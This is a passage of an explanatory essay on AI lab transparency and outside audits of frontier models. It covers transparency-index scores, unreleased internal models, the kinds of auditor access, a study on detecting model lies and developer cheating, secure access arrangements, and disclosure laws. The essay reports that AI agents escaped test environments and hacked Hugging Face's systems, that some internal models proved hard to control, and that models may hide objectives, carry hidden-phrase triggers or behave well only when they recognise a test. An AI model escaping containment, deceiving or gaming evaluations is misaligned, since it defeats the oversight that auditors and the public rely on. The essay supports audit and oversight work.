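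There are still signs of a real decline. Most of the companies the Index scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Ranks, which depend less on the criteria than scores do, also changed. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places for openness in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

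Fear of theft explains little of this. A thief gains nothing from knowing how people use a model or how much electricity went into training it. Publishing weights doesn't make a company open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

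IBM's score shows how much a company can disclose, though IBM doesn't train frontier models and has fewer secrets that rivals would want. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain nothing from a high one.

### Models that stay inside the labs

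The Index scores companies on their flagship models, so it can't assess models they haven't released. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

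Kokotajlo's forecast was partly right. The strongest models are inside the labs, and few people can test them. But their existence is public, because Anthropic announced its Model 2 in August and employees talked to Axios. The employees mainly feared what the models might do, rather than theft. A lab that holds back a model for that reason can still use it, so outsiders have good reason to want to see how it behaves.

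In *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post of July 2026, Cleo Nardo worried about a growing gap between the models that lab employees use and those available to outside safety researchers and auditors. Short delays before release had done little harm because each model was only slightly better than the last, but they would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. In one forecast that Nardo used, AI makes the labs' software research 84 times faster by February 2029, while outsiders with models three months older work only 9 times faster. Nardo expected the forecast to overstate the gap.

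Nardo had wrongly expected poor security at outside organisations to be the main obstacle to access. When Anthropic first shared Mythos, it chose organisations that ran critical software, whether or not they were the most secure. The American government then became an obstacle as well. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators and for people who defend computer systems. Labs have treated these groups differently. In November, for instance, OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). That may help defenders, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find out whether the model is honest.

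However, labs have a financial reason not to withhold models for long. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who has written transparency proposals with Kokotajlo, arguing that labs have only a short time to earn back their costs before competitors catch up. Ball wrote that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies. This is a good reason to expect that most models will reach the public eventually, but it is less reassuring about a model that is worth more to a lab for doing its own research than as a product.

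### What each kind of access lets an auditor do

An auditor who is given access may still see very little. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compared what outsiders can do with different kinds of access. As far as they knew, companies that volunteered for audits at the time let auditors do little more than send the model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. The table lists the main kinds of access.

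| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Can the weights stay with the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an API | Run standard tests and look for harmful answers by trial and error | Yes |
| Answers and the probability of each word | Use the probabilities to find harmful answers faster | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further | Look for dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden | Yes, if the lab's computers do the training |
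| Activations and other internal signals | Study how the model reaches an answer, and calculate attacks instead of guessing them | Yes, if the auditor works on the lab's computers |
| A full copy of the weights | All of the above, on the auditor's own computers | No |
| Documents, code and training data | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision, and check what the lab's own tests found | Yes |

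Black-box tests cannot cover every possible question, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure, such as misbehavior triggered by a hidden phrase. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

Cen and Alur defended this kind of access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They considered it the minimum any auditor should have, but thought it had strengths. An auditor can ask an AI system as many questions as necessary, doesn't need to understand how it works, and sees how it will actually behave. This argument is fair for a product already on sale, but weaker for a model that might behave well only because it has recognised a test.

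Goyal, Cen and Ho later measured how much the extra access helps auditors. Their November 2026 paper, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor, then varied how much of the audited model it could see, how many examples it had and how large it was.

In the first audit, the network had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the model's internals hardly helped, because the answer depends only on the model's outputs. More examples and a larger network helped more.

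In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. A network trying to detect this from the answers alone scored about 0.5, however many examples it had, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection improved as the network saw more of the model's internal layers. The models in these two audits were tiny, with five inputs each, but in general, someone who sees only what a company chooses to send back has little chance of noticing a plausible substitute.

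The third audit tested whether the network could detect when four language models, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters, were lying. The network scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internal layers. With access to the layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 using just 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

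With all the data and full access, the network averaged 0.99 on the type of lie it had trained on but 0.67 on new types. For one type, it detected Llama's lies about as well as guessing would. More access made some results worse, possibly because the network had learned details peculiar to its training examples. An auditor with every internal signal could therefore still miss an unfamiliar kind of lie.

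Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as more data for less access. Their results support this for the audit of unfair treatment, but not for catching a dishonest developer, where no amount of data made up for seeing only the model's answers. They also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

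### Letting auditors in without letting the weights out

According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor can do everything on a lab's own computers that they could do with a full copy of the weights, except copy them, as long as the lab lets them run whatever tests they like. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It is a stronger form of structured access, and it removes most of the technical reasons for publishing weights. It may even suit a university better, since Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running the largest version of Llama 3.1 on one's own machines would require at least $200,000 worth of chips.

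Outside auditors' access also has to be secure. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks after consulting 39 experts, including some from frontier labs. They rated the risk of theft as medium even for an auditor who can only ask the model questions, because the answers allow distillation, and as high for anyone who can read the weights and other internals. They were most worried overall about auditors who can change the model, since an intruder using an auditor's account might plant a hidden fault that affects every later user.

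These ratings are rough, as Hurel and colleagues admit, and some of the threats are hypothetical. But Meta had already lost control of LLaMA's weights in 2023 because it was careless with outside access.

Most of the precautions that Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary. They say labs should screen auditors, record what they do, let them fine-tune only in an isolated copy of the system, and make their passwords expire when the work ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes clean rooms, isolated places where auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it away.

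More ambitious tools would let auditors check claims about a model without seeing the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention two in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an auditor's test on a model without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model, such as a test score, without revealing anything else. Brundage conceded in 2025 that this kind of protected hardware didn't yet work for frontier models, so a guarded room is more practical for now.

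Better security could make it easier for labs to give outsiders access. A commenter on Nardo's post expected labs to trust their own employees less and less, and to build systems that stay safe even if a spy has an employee's account. Once a lab has built fine-tuning tools that are safe for a possible spy to use, offering them to an outside researcher takes little extra effort. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that security makes outside access harder, but it will only happen if labs want to let outsiders in.

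Labs have so far been hesitant to give outside evaluators deeper access. Two years after Casper and colleagues criticised black-box audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that most outside evaluations were still black-box. There are exceptions. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that OpenAI had let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. But a commenter on Nardo's post wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without the filters on AI research.

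Limits on outside investigation can have little to do with protecting model weights, as an incident in 2026 showed. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could investigate only seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Working in OpenAI's offices was a reasonable way to protect its secrets, but the short visit and fixed list of questions added no protection for the weights. METR could also have questioned the model without taking a copy of it.

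### Disclosure laws and promised audits

Kokotajlo doubted that labs would become more transparent voluntarily, so he wanted governments to require some transparency. California was the first to do so, with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. It also bars them from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. Employees can report what they know without disclosing model weights, and they may be the only people who know about an unreleased model.

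The law's incident-reporting rules are narrower. They cover only a "critical safety incident", which Goyal and colleagues describe as one involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, and the law didn't require OpenAI to report it. A broader definition would fix this without requiring outside access to the model.

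The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives auditors more. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal components and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must also protect the model while giving this access. But the code doesn't define "sufficient" or "appropriate", and Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on either. A company reluctant to let auditors in can easily cite security as its reason.

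Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, so it doesn't need a copy of the weights to evaluate a model. It is less clear whether its powers cover models that a lab never sells. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers labs' internal testing. Formal investigations may soon test that argument. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

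The United States has relied mostly on promises. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require frontier companies to undergo audits. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might be expected to check, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

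Auditors on the lab's premises can examine even an unreleased model thoroughly without adding much to the risk of theft. They can question it, fine-tune an isolated copy and read its activations while the weights stay on site. Ensuring the auditors' independence is harder. Goyal and colleagues point out that a few embedded evaluators can have deep access, while a larger group of outside auditors would be more independent but see less. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has an obvious incentive to avoid criticising it, as does, to some extent, any organisation that needs the lab's permission to do its work. A METR employee wrote under Nardo's post that METR isn't very adversarial towards labs from day to day, but that it always states in its reports which version of a model it tested. The employee guessed that METR would go to the government if a lack of access left it unable to rule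 out an imminent catastrophe.
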